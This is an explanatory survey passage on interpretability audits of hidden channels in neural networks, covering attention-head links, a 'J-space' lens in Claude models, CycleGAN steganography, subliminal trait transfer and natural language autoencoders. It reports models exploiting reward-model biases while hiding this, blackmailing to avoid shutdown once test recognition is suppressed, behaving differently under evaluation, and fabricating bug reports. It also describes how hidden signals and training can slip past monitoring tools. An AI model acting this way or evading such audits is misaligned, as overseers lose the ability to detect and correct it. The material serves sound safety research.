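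Attention heads use only some of these directions. In each head, the query-key (QK) calculation determines which earlier tokens the head takes information from, and the output-value (OV) calculation determines what it copies. In GPT-2 small, a head first reduces the 768 numbers to 64, so each calculation ignores anything perpendicular to the 64 directions it reads. The head later expands its result back to 768 numbers. A later head can pick up an earlier head's output directly only if the directions they use overlap. Some overlap is unavoidable because the model has 144 heads using 64 directions each, and 144 × 64 is far more than 768.

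### Finding a channel in the weights

Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) proposed a score for how strongly two heads are connected. If W₁ is the matrix with which the earlier head writes and W₂ the matrix with which the later one reads, the score is

‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is zero if the later head reads none of the directions in which the earlier one writes. It requires only the weights, so an auditor could in principle map a model's internal channels without running it.

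Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (*Talking Heads*, 2024) applied the score to pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to communicate. These pairs often scored no higher than random ones. They then used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Scoring the components individually made the connections clear. In one head, a single component scored five standard deviations above the average for that head.

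These heads help complete sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". A mover head copies a name from earlier in the text, and inhibition heads steer it away from John, who has been mentioned twice. Merullo and colleagues measured this effect by subtracting the mover head's attention to the first John from its attention to Mary. Deleting the best-connected component of an inhibition head lowered the difference by 7–14% in most cases. Keeping only the best-connected component in each inhibition head lowered it from 0.7 to 0.3, so these components carry a good part of the signal but not all of it.

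To find out what one component of an attention head conveys, researchers replaced the head's output with a vector along the single direction in which that component writes, and varied the vector's length. At one end of the line the mover head avoided the first name in the text, and at the other end it avoided the second, whichever names they were. The component therefore conveys a name's position rather than the name itself, so an auditor who had collected examples by name would have found no pattern.

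Such edits can mislead, since changing a subspace may affect behaviour through a route the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues checked for this by copying the channel's content between pairs of nearly identical sentences. This removed 97.5% of the gap between the two names' scores, but switched the model's answer in only 35% of cases. Copying along a direction that other researchers had optimised for the purpose switched the answer in 45.1% of cases. The channel influences the choice of name, but reading it would not be enough to predict every answer.

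### Recalling an item from a list

Merullo and colleagues then studied a task with more than two candidates. Each prompt lists several things to buy, such as a pencil, a cup and a pear, then mentions all but one of them in a different order. The model must output the missing item. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows, and tends to choose the last item whether or not it is right.

One component alone could direct the mover head only to the first or last item, so the researchers varied three together, trying every combination of 21 values for each, and recorded which item the head attended to most. The resulting three-dimensional map had a separate wedge-shaped region for each position in the list. As the list grew to around nine or ten items, the wedges became thin and started to break up. If the mover head can distinguish about nine positions, the three continuous components convey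 only about 3.2 bits.

Setting the components to the region for the correct item raised accuracy from 64% to 86% on lists of three. On lists of eight, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves on lists of four. But the researchers chose the region using the position of the right answer, which the model was supposed to work out. The result shows that the mover head can use the value in the channel and that the model often puts the wrong value there, but not that the edited model is better at finding the missing item by itself.

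This audit of one small channel is unusually complete because the researchers could state what the message means, replace it and predict what would happen. But they were helped a great deal by earlier work, which had already identified the heads and their roles. When they used the weights to look for new connections, they found a head strongly linked to the mover head but could only partly establish what it does. It seems to pick out words that would suit the current sentence, but editing its output had inconsistent effects.

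The method also missed a known connection in which an earlier head affects which tokens a later head can find. No single component stood out for this type of communication, so an auditor can't conclude from a low score that two heads don't communicate. The method also can't compute all the scores for models that encode word order by rotating queries and keys, as many newer language models do.

### The verbalizable workspace

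The inhibition channel serves a few heads. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked in Anthropic's Claude models for a format that many parts of a model share. Their idea comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a store the whole brain can read. Goyal and colleagues built a shared memory into their networks, but a shared format in Claude would have to have developed in training.

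They searched for it by asking which directions in the residual stream make the model more likely to output a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change to the stream h at one token alters the final layer's vector at that token and those after it. They averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, scores every token in the vocabulary by applying J to a residual vector and then applying the model's unembedding. The averaging is meant to pick out directions that generally make the model more likely to produce a word, rather than directions that happen to produce it in one context.

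Each token now has its own direction. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, unrestricted combinations of these directions could describe almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors that can be made by adding positive amounts of only a few token directions, usually 25 at most. The J-space has no neurons of its own and is superposed on everything else in the stream. It also seems to work as a shared store only from a little over a third of the way through the network to just before the end.

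About 25 token directions, many of them near-synonyms, are typically active at once in those layers, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the stream. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six words were detectable at any point, with one or two in any single layer. When it read lists of animals, nearly all 80 words were detectable within the first few items, including ones the model had not read yet, because the J-space was representing the category. This is still a wide channel by the standards of the depot. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the choice of which 25 directions are active could carry about 330 bits at each token and layer, before counting their strengths.

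### Swapping the contents

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must identify an animal that neither the prompt nor the answer names. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Similar swaps on 50 such prompts produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

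These successes leave open whether the same information is equally usable elsewhere in the stream. The researchers therefore estimated each concept's full vector without the lens, split it into the part inside the J-space and the remainder, and swapped the parts separately. They used two tasks, in which the model had to name an example of a category, such as a sport, or answer a two-step question like the one about the spider.

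| What they swapped | New example among top five outputs | Two-step answer changed as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part held only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the first task and 10–15% in the second. The last row matters most to an auditor because it shows that the remainder worked mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. The J-space is therefore close to a real bottleneck for these tasks. The naming result is less surprising than the reasoning result, since the researchers chose the directions for their effect on the model's words.

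Other tasks bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so an auditor who only read the lens could not have told which tasks depended on the J-space. Lowe and colleagues found the same gap between signalling and listening in communicating networks.

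Sometimes the lens does not show information that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke lines in the right places, which requires tracking their length, but the lens showed numbers only when a question required the model to state the length. More generally, deleting the ten strongest token directions across many layers barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and grammar judgements but reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. The researchers cannot predict whether the deletion will affect a new task.

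### Reading it for hidden intentions

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. "Reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's responses, even when the prompt was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared there in a comparison model without this training. These words would have given an auditor who didn't know about the objective a good reason to investigate.

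They also placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and often remarked that the situation looked like a test. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", such remarks fell from 71% of runs to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail 13 times. They conclude that the model had held back partly because it recognised the test.

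Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses to the work. In one, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, questions the blackmail result. He suggests that removing the direction for "fake" may change the model's behavior only by stopping it from writing the word, since what it writes affects what it does next. Nanda still expects some real effect, because the original model avoided blackmail even when it did not mention a test.

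He accepts that models have a working memory of this kind and that the lens gives partial access to it. His team's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, an openly available model, had mixed results. Tests in several languages worked, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, which he thinks could be due to experimental error or a weaker model. In two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate fact. "France" may therefore change the answer in Qwen only because its direction resembles that of "Paris". The Claude experiments had addressed this possibility by showing that the intermediate swap takes effect in earlier layers than the answer swap.

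Nanda expects many false positives and recommends the lens for suggesting hypotheses, not for confirming them. Caution is needed partly because the lens lists words without showing how they are related. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results and ignored them, and again when Opus 4.6 was about to present a fabricated software bug as real. An auditor needs other evidence to tell who is deceiving whom. The lens may also miss concepts that have no one-token name or scatter them over several words, and the researchers cannot make sense of some readings.

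### What keeps information in the channel

A transformer's design does not force information through the J-space or the inhibition channel. The residual stream is far wider than either, and every later layer can read the rest of it. Nanda argues that shared directions develop because many parts of the model use the same concept. If only one part produces a concept and only one other part reads it, the two can communicate without the shared direction. This exception is troubling for an auditor looking for a rare, specialised behaviour, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misconduct might bypass the J-space.

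Training also changes what the channel contains. Two versions of a Claude model, from before and after it was trained to act as an assistant, were given the same message from a user who had taken a dangerous dose of a painkiller and felt no pain. Partway through the message, the lens showed "pain" and "feels" in the earlier version, and "unsafe" and "dangerous" in the later one.

In another experiment, the researchers deliberately changed the contents of the J-space. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to reply with ethical principles. In later tests, words such as "honestly" became more common in the J-space even when nobody asked the model to reflect. On one test, in which the model had to report on work containing a fabricated bug, its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 such words raised the score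 to 0.22, so the new contents caused most of the improvement. On a second test, removing 63 such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

In that case the readable words and the behaviour changed together, but training could separate them. If a developer penalised a model whenever "fake" appeared in the lens, the model could learn to stop fabricating, or to represent the fabrication in directions that the lens doesn't cover. Either way, "fake" would appear less often. Nanda also expects that models trained extensively to reason in vectors instead of text may drift away from directions that correspond to human words. An auditor would then have to repeat the swapping tests after each round of training, because recomputing the lens would give a new list of words without showing whether the model still relied on them.

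## Signals hidden in ordinary-looking images and numbers

Auditors have an obvious reason to be careful with the residual vectors inside a transformer, because nobody can read them without tools. But a person can look at an entire image or list of numbers and believe there is nothing more to find. In two well-studied cases, people could inspect the whole message and still missed information that changed the receiver's behavior.

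### A street map that contained a photograph

CycleGAN is a 2017 method for translating images between two styles, such as aerial photographs and street maps, without matching pairs to learn from. One network, F, turns a photograph x into a map. Another, G, turns a map y into a photograph. Two more networks, called discriminators, learn to tell real images from generated ones, and training rewards F and G for images that the discriminators accept. F could satisfy them with a convincing map of somewhere else, so CycleGAN also penalises failure to rebuild the original image:

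|G(F(x)) − x| + |F(G(y)) − y|

The idea was that F would have to draw the right roads and buildings, because G would need them to rebuild the photograph.

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps and found that the rebuilt photographs were suspiciously accurate. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The same area was plain grey on the generated map, yet the dots reappeared in the rebuilt photograph. G rebuilds the photograph from the map alone, so the map had to contain the dots in some form.

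The researchers increased the local contrast of the generated map and found fine texture in areas that looked blank, while a real map treated the same way had none. They also added random noise to generated maps before passing them to G. Noise with a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see, disrupted the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly across neighbouring pixels had much less effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in faint variation from pixel to pixel, not in the visible roads and blocks.

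To test whether particular patterns caused particular details, Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a photograph of a field and subtracted the original map from the new one. They did this for two tree positions and got two faint patterns. When they added both to the original map, G drew both trees. But adding one of the patterns to a map of a different place did not reliably produce a tree, so an auditor couldn't simply compile a dictionary of patterns and their meanings.

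### Why training rewards the hidden pattern

Many different photographs correspond to the same map, since maps leave out details like roof colours and the positions of trees. If F drew an ordinary map, G would have to guess these details, and wrong guesses would increase the loss. A faint pattern in the map that encodes the details lowers the loss, and the discriminators don't penalise a pattern they fail to detect. The objective rewards accurate reconstruction and a realistic appearance, and this code provides both, so nothing in training needs to represent the idea of hiding.

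G also became more sensitive to small changes in the maps as F learned to make them. Chu and colleagues could make G produce almost any photograph they chose by adding an invisible pattern to an unrelated map, and the pattern needed became fainter as training went on.

The code is useful because photographs contain more detail than maps, but a network may develop such a code even without that mismatch. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, found signs of the same behaviour in a network that translated images of one simulated actor into images of another, where each image had exactly one correct counterpart.

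They also found that a reconstruction can be accurate even when the visible message is wrong. When CycleGAN translated frames from a video game into colour-coded label maps, it labelled a car as part building and part tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly. Text descriptions of activations have the same problem.

### What noise and filters achieved

Bashkirova and colleagues tried two remedies. The first added noise to every generated map during training, before it reached G, so that F could not rely on a faint code. The second added an extra discriminator, which was given the original and rebuilt images together and trained to tell which was which.

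To measure what remained hidden, they changed every pixel of a generated map to the nearest colour in the map's legend. This keeps the content a person would read and removes small variations in colour. They then measured how much the reconstruction error rose:

| Training | Rise in error, game frames | Rise in error, aerial photographs | Label accuracy, game frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CycleGAN | 27.4 | 21.8 | 22.6% |
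| With noise | 9.2 | 12.3 | 24.0% |
| With extra discriminator | 11.4 | 7.5 | 23.7% |

Both remedies made the receiver rely more on the visible map, but neither eliminated the hidden information. With the extra discriminator, the maps still concealed road markings. A map can also be wrong even when the rise in error is small. UNIT, another translation method, scored 6.4 on the game frames, better than either remedy, but its label accuracy was only 7.5%.

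Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, compared ways to stop CycleGAN from hiding signals in the microscope images of cell nuclei it generated from outlines. In one image from the unmodified method, only one nucleus was visible, yet the receiver rebuilt almost all the outlines. Adding noise removed the hidden signal but made training unstable. A network that removes noise from images reduced the signal but did not eliminate it. A filter that deleted the finest half of the image's detail left no trace of the signal.

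They then trained a separate network on the generated images to find nuclei, and tested it on real ones. On the more varied of two datasets, the score combining missed nuclei and false alarms was 74.0% with the filter and 68.6% with no remedy. With noise, it averaged 50.3%, with a standard deviation of 37 points over three runs. The filter is the most practical of these remedies, but it blocks only the part of the channel where researchers already knew to look, so a code in coarser detail could still pass through.

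*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that noise and blur, which researchers by then often regarded as an easy fix, leave the cause of hidden signals in place. A network that must rebuild a street map's town names from a satellite image can do so only with a hidden code, because the satellite image has nowhere to show them. StegoGAN gives such content a separate, explicit path and adds noise to the image to discourage hidden codes. This puts the extra information in a known place, as do the side channels that some designers add to concept bottleneck models. The finished model can also leave that information out, and in the paper's comparisons it no longer invented town names or highways.

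### A preference that passes through numbers

F and G trained together, so their shared code isn't very surprising. But in subliminal learning, nobody trains the sender to communicate anything. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) described this effect in distillation, where one language model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher.

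In the basic experiment, researchers give the teacher a trait, for example with an instruction saying that it loves owls. The teacher then continues sequences of random numbers, and a filter removes any output that refers to the trait. A student that starts as a copy of the same underlying model trains on the remaining output, while a control student trains on numbers from a model without the instruction. The researchers then ask both students for their favourite animal, in prompts that mention neither owls nor numbers. Students tended to pick up their teacher's trait. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect when the trait was misaligned behaviour, and when the training data was computer code or written reasoning.

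In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment with 10,000 filtered sequences per teacher, each of up to ten numbers from 0 to 999. The general result held in Qwen2.5-7B, and some of the new traits they tested transferred more strongly. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump, the student named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control.

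But the effect was far from universal. It was weaker in Gemma3-4B than in Qwen, and barely present in Ministral-8B. Students of Qwen teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers were less likely than the control to name those animals. Sequences of chess moves transferred preferences less well than numbers did, though many of the moves were illegal, which may have added noise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured transfer between 30 traits and also found that the strength of the effect varied substantially by trait.

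Students may also learn something different from the trait the experimenters had in mind. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examined how students trained only on numbers represented images. In 53 of 56 students, images became more closely associated with the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher hated owls, although its students never named the owl as their favourite. An auditor who asked only about favourites would have missed the change.

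Some transferred traits are much more complicated than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used number sequences to teach a student to switch to French after a female name, although the sequences contained neither names nor French. One version used 90,000 sequences along with the teacher's scores for its 32 most likely tokens at each step. Another used 4.5 million sequences without the scores. A harder task, reproducing the outputs of a random network, transferred significantly only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, and the student never matched the teacher.

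### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer generally depends on the teacher and student having the same starting weights, and proved a theorem that explains why. An approximate version of the argument needs only a few steps. Suppose both models start with weights θ, and giving the teacher its trait changes its weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let the matrix J describe how each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first update is proportional to JᵀJΔ, averaged over the inputs. The product of this update with Δ shows whether the student moves towards the teacher:

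Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student moves either partly towards the teacher or at right angles to that direction. The argument holds even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. It fails if the models start with different weights, because the same change to a weight can then have different effects in each. It also covers only a small step and doesn't predict how much of the trait will transfer.

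The effect occurs without language in a small image network. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its outputs, and has a few extra outputs that this training never uses. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher and learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of pure noise. It then recognises digits well above chance, although it has never trained on images of digits. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, repeated this and confirmed that students whose starting weights differed from the teacher's performed at chance.

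### Searching the numbers themselves

Comparing a teacher model's numbers with those of a control may not reveal the teacher's trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier to distinguish number sequences from a teacher that preferred pandas from control sequences. Its AUC was 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and they concluded that no particular number conveyed the preference.

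*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reached a different result with much smaller models. The experimenters counted how often a biased teacher began its answer with each number, then replaced all the numbers in its sequences with random draws from those counts. This removed any pattern in the order of the numbers, but students still showed 40–92% of the original transfer, depending on the trait and model. In these models, number frequencies carried much of the trait, and an auditor could have found them by counting.

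The two results may be compatible. If the AUC of 0.53 reflects a real difference and the classifier's scores are normally distributed, the average scores for the two kinds of sequence differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. That difference is almost useless for judging one sequence, but over 10,000 sequences from each teacher it is more than seven standard errors, and the student trains on all 10,000. Because a signal too weak to find in any one message can still be strong across many, an auditor should compare whole datasets.

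### Which audits worked

Madl found that whether an auditor can predict or detect the transfer depends on which part of the network carries the trait. In the digit network, the hidden layers carry it. Madl's test, called coverage, is the cosine of the angle between the student's first update and Δ, the change that gave the teacher its ability. An auditor can calculate it before training the student. Across 54 kinds of noise image, coverage ranked the kinds almost perfectly by how much transfer they produced, with a correlation of 0.95. For one new kind of noise that Madl had expected to transfer little, coverage predicted an accuracy of 81.5%, and the student reached 82.5%.

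A student model can learn its teacher's preference for a word even when that word is left out of the training loss. Madl trained a teacher to favour a word such as "seven", then trained a student to copy the teacher's next-token probabilities on random text, leaving "seven" out of the loss. The student's probability of producing "seven" still rose from 0.007% to about 50%. The unembedding gives related words similar directions, so training the student to raise "eight" and "nine" also raised "seven". Removing the overlap between the direction for "seven" and those of its neighbours cut the probability to below 0.1%, while a random edit of the same size had no effect.

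This kind of transfer also worked between different starting models, because separately trained models develop similar relationships between words. A student built from a different model with the same set of tokens acquired the preference just as strongly. An auditor who relied on the models being different, or on low coverage, would have wrongly called the training safe.

The finished student was much easier to audit. Madl compared its word probabilities with those of students whose teachers had no trait, and looked for the word whose probability had risen most abnormally. This method distinguished affected students from unaffected ones with an AUC above 0.99, without access to the teacher or advance knowledge of the word. The auditor could then remove the preference by editing that word's direction.

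Neither approach worked for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's claim whether or not it is true. Madl left words such as "yes", "no" and "wrong" out of the training loss, but the student still acquired 63% of the teacher's effect. Leaving out related words as well reduced this only to 59%. Training only the unembedding transferred 8%, while training only the rest of the network transferred 66%, so the hidden layers carried most of the effect.

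| What transferred | Test before training | Test on the finished student | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | Coverage works | – | – |
| Preference for one word | Coverage is unreliable | Finds the word | Edit the word's direction |
| Sycophancy | Coverage is too weak to use | Detects an anomaly but no responsible word | None found |

For the tests before training, the auditor had the teacher's weights and full output probabilities, but coverage for sycophancy was only slightly positive and couldn't support a pass mark. The scan of the finished student detected a change, but editing the words it flagged left the sycophancy intact. Madl also used harmless stand-ins to build a behaviour with a secret trigger, and the audits also failed to detect it.

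The tests Madl tried did not give an auditor a usable way to detect these traits, but that doesn't prove the traits are undetectable. The sycophancy measurements used only about 20 factual claims, and the training prompts also contained claims for the student to agree or disagree with, so the data were more closely related to the trait than random numbers would be. Unlike the original experiments, the word experiments gave the student the teacher's probabilities for related words. When Madl used number sequences to transfer a favourite digit, the same carrier was present but the effect was small, with a probability of about 1.7%. Madl cites Schrodi and colleagues, who found that animal preferences still transferred after they removed the words most closely related to the trait. Auditors also have no test yet for predicting which carrier an unknown trait will use.

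### Capacity that the visible content leaves unused

The maps and the number sequences both had far more capacity than their visible content needed. A map of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each has 196,608 values. Each value could carry one bit by being left alone or made one level brighter, a change a person wouldn't see. That gives about 24 kilobytes, enough for a compressed photograph of the same dimensions. Ten numbers between 0 and 999 can carry about 100 bits, and 10,000 such sequences about a million, while picking one of ten animals takes only 3.3 bits. Any plausible numbers satisfy the task, so nearly all of this capacity is free to vary with the teacher's weights.

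How much of the information in a signal is usable depends on the reader, and in both cases the receiver could use variation that people ignore. G had learned to respond to tiny differences in colour. The student and teacher start with the same weights, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers tends to reproduce some of the weight changes behind those numbers.

More spare capacity doesn't necessarily mean more transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues expected transfer to weaken when they restricted the teacher to numbers with one or two digits, but it grew stronger for nearly every animal. They suggest that a smaller set of numbers concentrates the signal. Spare capacity could still be the carrier, because 10,000 sequences of ten single digits can hold about 330,000 bits. But the result means a designer can't expect to prevent transfer by making the messages somewhat smaller.

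Removing the spare capacity requires knowing which differences don't matter. The map's legend defines which colours have meaning, so changing each pixel to the nearest legend colour works as a test. Madl found a rough equivalent for word preferences, where storing the student's weights in a less precise 16-bit format during training reduced transfer from 51% to 4% in one model and from 79% to 16% in another. The same change barely affected sycophancy. For text, the natural equivalent is paraphrasing each message. However, Madl cites two studies in which hidden traits survived paraphrasing, so the variation that carries a trait may not be limited to word choice.

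## Natural language autoencoders: a text channel between two networks

English prose also has spare capacity, since a writer can word the same content in many ways. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a few paragraphs of English as the only channel between two networks. One network describes an activation vector from a language model, and the other rebuilds the vector from the description. An auditor can read every message without tools, and each message can be scored by the error in the rebuilt vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method at about the same time.

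### How the two networks train

The target is the language model under study, and its weights stay fixed. The sender starts as a copy of the target. It is prompted to explain a vector, and the target's activation replaces one token in that prompt. The sender does not receive the target's input text. The receiver is another copy of the target, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It takes the explanation as input and outputs a vector.

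Training minimises the average of

|h − AR(z)|²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the explanation, and AR(z) is the vector the receiver rebuilds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of |h − h̄|²

The vector h̄ is the average activation.

The receiver learns by ordinary regression. The sender outputs discrete words, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the receiver's error is smaller.

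If training starts from plain copies of the target, the sender writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a token. In some early runs, FVE rose while the text turned into gibberish. The researchers therefore added a warm start, for which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text cut off at random points and summarized what a language model might be "thinking about" there. The sender learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the receiver learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8, with a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving the sender's word probabilities away from those it had after the warm start.

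Fraser-Taliente and colleagues stress that the reconstruction objective does not require an explanation to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. If the sender wrote "French" whenever the target was reading German, and "German" whenever it was reading French, the receiver could learn the swap and rebuild the vectors just as accurately. Only the warm start and the penalty favour the usual meanings.

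The explanations are also limited to under 500 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an arbitrary string of that length can carry about 8,300 bits. Ordinary English of the same length has roughly 2,000 letters and carries about 2,000–3,000 bits, at 1 to 1.5 bits per letter. Either way, there are far too many possible messages for an auditor to test them all.

### Editing the explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it completed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation already mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", passed both versions to the receiver, and took the difference:

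Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

They then added a scaled version of Δ to the target's activation at the line break. When the addition was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is good evidence that the receiver gives "rabbit" and "mouse" roughly their English meanings, since the difference between them pushes the target in the expected direction. It is weaker evidence about the sender, because Δ depends only on the two texts and the receiver, and someone who had never seen the sender's explanation could have written both texts. Adding Δ may also have made the word "mouse" more likely without changing any plan.

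A second experiment addressed that last possibility. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and added the resulting vector at a single token. Odd answers became much more common, and a random vector had less effect. Neither word names a number, so the edit probably changed how the model represented the incentive. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and does not seem to occur through the model's public interface.

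The most convincing case involved early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the first plausible hint of Russian. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples, which gave them evidence from outside the model.

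### Using explanations in an audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a hidden motive. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it established that the target had learned about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

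Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement, but most of the audits still failed. NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditors found.

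The researchers trained this NLA only on generic text, so it could not have learned about the Oxford study from its training examples. But the sender started as a copy of the misaligned model, whose weights already contained knowledge of the study. An explanation that mentions reward-model biases could therefore draw on the sender's weights as well as the activation. An auditor can learn something about the model from either source, but only the activation shows what the model was processing at that token. The explanations also varied by layer, and those from an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but never the general idea of reward-model bias.

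Anthropic also uses NLAs to estimate how often a model suspects that it is being tested. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the NLA explanations showed signs of suspicion in 16% of transcripts, although Claude never expressed any. The figure was under 1% for ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to let their data be used in training. Nobody can observe the suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure responded to changes that should affect it. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the measured rate, and adding a vector associated with being tested raised it.

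The researchers recommend using the measure only for comparisons. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing suspicion if the explanation of any one token did. On a test involving blackmail, this method detected less suspicion than the model openly expressed, because few of the sampled tokens came from the relevant passage. An auditor who finds no suspicion in a sample therefore can't conclude that the model suspected nothing.

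### False claims

To find out how often the explanations are wrong, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model split them into claims and check each one against the text the target had been reading. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who tested NLAs independently in July 2026, give these rates for Opus 4.6:

| Type of claim | Judged plausible | Judged implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Theme of the text | 64% | 36% |
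| Named person, place or thing | 28% | 72% |
| Specific detail, such as a quotation | 24% | 76% |

False claims were usually at least related to the subject. One explanation of the carrot couplet attributed the line "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt, which contained no such line. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more often true. Deleting a true claim also increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading explanations for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

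These rates cover only claims about the text. An auditor can catch an invented quotation by looking at the prompt, but has no such check for a claim that the model is planning something. The paper lists other limitations:

- The sender may infer things that the activation doesn't encode, and nobody can trace a claim to a particular part of the vector.
- Some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, may be impossible for the model to put into words.
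- Each explanation takes about 500 tokens to write, so explaining every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. They gave one judge model only the explanation and asked it to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options. Another judge compared the explanation's claims with the text:

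| Target model | Correct continuation picked | Claims without support in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The explanations carried plenty of usable information, but most of their claims had no support in the text. Many of these unsupported claims were plainly wrong. One source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation gave Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. An unsupported claim can still be true. If a model is planning to write "rabbit", a correct description of the plan has no support in the text so far.

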